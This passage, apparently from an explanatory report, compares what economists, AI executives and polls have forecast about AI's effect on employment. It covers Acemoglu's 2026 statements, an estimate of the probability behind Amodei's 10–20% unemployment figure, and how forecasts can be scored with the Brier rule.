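| September 2017 | Clark Center | "Uncertain", with a confidence of 7, whether robots and AI would substantially raise long-term unemployment if institutions and training stayed fixed |
| May 2026 | Clark Center | Commented that a "pro-worker" path for AI would avoid a large rise in unemployment, but that this is "not what is pursued" |
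| May 2026 | Clark Center | "Uncertain" whether AI will reduce the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers |
| June 2026 | Wall Street Journal | Net job losses, and less demand for white-collar jobs |
| July 13, 2026 | Joint statement | Signed |
| July 14, 2026 | Newsletter interview | AI can "definitely" do 10% of jobs within ten years |

The interview is easy to misreport. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, summarizes Acemoglu as saying that "10 percent job displacement within the next decade is likely". Acemoglu actually said that "10 percent of tasks, 10 percent of jobs, can be done by AI". He added that the disruption would be huge, so he probably expects considerable displacement. But people may still hold jobs that AI can do. The summary replaced a definite claim about what AI can do with a less certain claim about how many jobs it will displace.

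In the same interview, Acemoglu said Dario Amodei had claimed that AI would do 40% or 50% of all entry-level jobs "within a couple of years", and called this unrealistic. Amodei had spoken only of white-collar entry-level jobs, and of one to five years. Acemoglu therefore rejected a stronger claim than the one Amodei made.

Acemoglu's 2026 answers are consistent if a single set of beliefs could produce all of them. Suppose he thinks AI will be able to do 10% of today's jobs by 2036, employers will use it to replace workers in half of those, and new jobs will equal 3% of today's total. The net loss is then 2%. Someone with these beliefs could answer "losses" to the Journal, sign the statement and say what he said in July. But so could someone who expects employers to automate 9% of jobs and new jobs to replace only 1%, for a net loss of 8%. His answers are therefore consistent, but they don't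 establish how large a loss he expects.

His answers about high-skilled work are the hardest to reconcile. In May he was uncertain about high-skilled earnings, but in June he predicted less demand for white-collar jobs, which usually means lower pay. White-collar work includes customer service, where he told the Clark Center he expected displacement, and that explains part of the difference. He also suggested that displaced high-skilled workers might take jobs from less skilled ones. The high-skilled workers would then stay employed, but a lawyer who becomes a clerk still earns less, so the two answers don't fully agree.

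His view of the technology has changed more clearly than his view of employment. He told Guggenheim that AI's acceleration over the past year had surprised him.

### How likely do economists think Amodei's 10–20% is?

Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Karger and colleagues did not ask economists how likely that was, but the economists' forecasts of unemployment at the start of 2030 allow an estimate. The median forecast was 5.0%, and the pooled distribution, which includes disagreement between economists, had a standard deviation of 2.534 points. A rate of 10% is therefore (10 − 5) / 2.534 = 1.97 standard deviations above the median. If the distribution is normal, the probability of unemployment above 10% is 2.4%.

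The economists' forecasts were asymmetrical, unlike a normal curve. Their median 10th percentile was 3.0%, two points below the center, while their median 90th percentile was 7.8%, nearly three points above it. The next table keeps the average at 5.0% and the standard deviation at 2.534 points but changes the shape of the curve.

| Assumed shape | Chance of 10% or more | Chance of 15% or more |
|---|---|---|
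| Normal curve | 2.4% | 0.004% |
| Beta curve, with a longer upper tail | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Lognormal curve, with a longer tail still | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Two peaks: usually near 4.5%, with a 5% chance of a crisis near 14% | 5.0% | 1.2% |

The shape of the curve changes the estimated chance of reaching 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, by a factor of two, and the chance of reaching 15%, the middle, by a factor of 300. The 10% estimate is therefore usable, but the 15% estimate mostly reflects the analyst's choice of curve.

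The beta curve is the most natural choice because Karger and colleagues used it for unemployment. The percentiles also suggest that the normal curve's figure is too low. A quarter of the economists put their 90th percentile at 9.8% or higher, so each of them saw at least a 10% chance of a rate that high. Even if the other three-quarters saw no chance, the group's average would be at least 2.5%. A figure of 4% or 5% is more plausible.

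This still doesn't match Amodei's claim exactly. The economists forecast the rate at one moment, while his claim would come true if unemployment reached 10% at any time before mid-2030. The American rate jumped to 14.8% in April 2020 but was below 4% by the end of 2021, so a forecast for early 2030 could miss a similar spike in 2028. On the other hand, the economists' figure includes recessions that have nothing to do with AI.

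Whether economists disagree with Amodei depends on what he meant by "could". They agree with him if he meant a 5% chance, but if he meant 25%, they think his scenario is about a fifth as likely as he does.

The same method helps explain the Clark Center's large "uncertain" vote. A normal curve fitted to the upper half of the typical economist's forecast (5.0% at the median, 7.8% at the 90th percentile) gives these chances of a rise from the 4.0% rate of January 2025:

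| If "substantial" means a rise of at least | Unemployment in 2030 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One point | 5% or more | 50% |
| Two points | 6% or more | 32% |
| Three points | 7% or more | 18% |

The panel considered different countries and a longer period, and few people took part in both exercises. But an economist who thought there was a one-in-three chance of a substantial rise could easily have voted "uncertain".

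### How quickly do opinions about AI go out of date?

Comparing records requires the date people answered, not the date the results were published. Chicago Booth Review reported the May poll in August. The forecasting survey took so long that economists who finished in February had seen AI systems that those who finished in October had not. The acceleration that surprised Acemoglu, which he dates to "the end of '25 and the beginning of '26", came in the middle of that survey.

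The scenarios in that survey are older still. Karger and colleagues described AI at the end of 2030 from the standpoint of 2025. According to a quiz in the survey, the longest software tasks AI could complete at least half the time in 2025 took a human a little over two hours. In the slow scenario, AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems" and can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours.

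AI exceeded the first of these descriptions four years early. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is close to the second description or beyond it. The scenario also includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and the proof is not evidence about those. Still, the 38.6% probability that economists gave to slow progress now looks too high.

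Their forecasts of work have probably aged less. Suppose economists now ruled out slow progress completely and divided its probability between the other two scenarios in proportion. Moderate progress would rise from 47.4% to 77%, and rapid progress from 14.0% to 23%. Multiplying these probabilities by the economists' median participation forecasts for 2050 gives

0.77 × 57.0% + 0.23 × 55.0% = 56.5%

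The same calculation with the original probabilities gives 57.6%. A drastic change of mind about AI would therefore lower the participation forecast by only about one point, because economists expected the scenarios to have similar effects.

This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the forecasts within each scenario are still current. If AI reaches the moderate scenario in 2027 instead of 2030, firms will have three more years to adopt it, and that scenario's forecasts for early 2030 will be too mild.

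### Who was right about 2025?

In 2014 Pew Research Center published a canvassing in which it had asked 1,896 technology experts and other interested people whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Of those who responded, 48% said yes and 52% said no. The deadline has passed, but nobody can say for certain which side was right.

Official data settle part of the question for the United States. Payroll jobs grew by nearly 20 million between 2014 and 2025. The share of adults with a job rose slightly, from about 59% to 60%, so population growth doesn't explain all of the increase in jobs. Some of the 48% had feared that masses of people would become unemployable, but this had not happened by January 2025, when unemployment was 4.0%.

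The canvassing was about jobs that technology displaced and created, but employment also depends on population, interest rates and much else, and in 2014 the country was still recovering from the Great Recession. Total employment therefore can't show which group was right. A rise of 20 million jobs could mean that other forces added 25 million and technology eliminated a net 5 million, in which case the 48% were right, or that other forces added 15 million and technology added a net 5 million, in which case the 52% were right.

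Economists can estimate displacement by comparing firms or regions that automated with similar ones that did not. These comparisons tend to miss new jobs elsewhere, such as in restaurants where people spend what they saved on cheaper goods. A pollster who wants a checkable answer should ask about total employment or the participation rate and leave causes to later research.

Even if the 52% were clearly right, that would be weak evidence about 2035, because they were judging the technology of 2014 to 2025, most of which could do far less than today's systems.

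### Are famous experts better forecasters?

The best-known test of expert forecasts is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock, who later co-wrote the forecasting survey with Karger, recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Over about two decades they made more than 80,000 forecasts, typically by giving probabilities for three possible outcomes, such as a rise, a fall or little change.

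On average, the experts did barely better than someone who gave each outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. The better-known experts were less accurate than the obscure ones. Tetlock linked this to the habit of explaining everything with one big idea. People who think this way, he argued, make the confident, quotable predictions that journalists like, but adjust their views too little when events contradict their predictions.

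Tetlock's finding is a good reason not to give a forecast about jobs extra weight because its author is famous, but a weaker reason to dismiss Amodei or Sam Altman. He found a tendency across a group, which is weak evidence about any one person, and his famous experts were mostly commentators. Amodei and Altman are well known for running AI companies, and they have seen systems that outsiders have not.

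The success of simple trend rules supports the economists' cautious forecasts only if AI turns out to be a fairly normal technology.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a measure of accuracy. The most common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

Score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Suppose that in November 2025, when American unemployment was 4.5%, two forecasters estimated the chance that it would be higher a year later. Rosa said 30% and Samir said 80%. The rate fell to 4.0%, so the outcome is 0:

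- Rosa scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.
- Samir scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, so Rosa did better than that and Samir did worse.

Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If Rosa believes the chance is 30% and says so, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she pretends to be certain that unemployment won't rise, it worsens to 0.3 × 1² + 0.7 × 0² = 0.30. If she exaggerates her doubt and says 50%, it is 0.25, which is also worse than 0.21.

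One result doesn't show that Rosa is the better forecaster, since events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. Scoring forecasters reliably takes many independent questions, and long-range forecasts about AI and jobs provide few. Participation, unemployment and growth in 2030 will all depend on the same economy, so someone who misjudges AI could get all of them wrong.

Most quotes can't be scored because they lack an exact outcome, a date or a probability. Amodei's 2025 remark is better than most because it gives a range and a deadline, but it gives no probability. If unemployment stays below 10% until mid-2030, his score will be 0.0025 if "could" meant 5% and 0.25 if it meant 50%.

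Polls often have the same problem, but William Nordhaus partly fixed it for his own vote in 2017. He strongly disagreed that long-term unemployment would rise substantially and told the Clark Center that his answer held "for at least the next 20 years", so readers can check it in 2037.

Of the four records, only the forecasting survey has answers that researchers can score properly. They can check whether about a tenth of the outcomes fall below the 10th-percentile forecasts and another tenth above the 90th. They can score forecasts for the rapid scenario only if rapid progress happens.

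Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts of the top AI company's annual recurring revenue at the end of December 2026, and plan to settle the question by April 2027. Revenue depends directly on how many people and firms pay for AI, so this early result should be more informative about AI than the unemployment rate. It will give a first indication of which groups understood the speed of adoption, though not of who is right about jobs.
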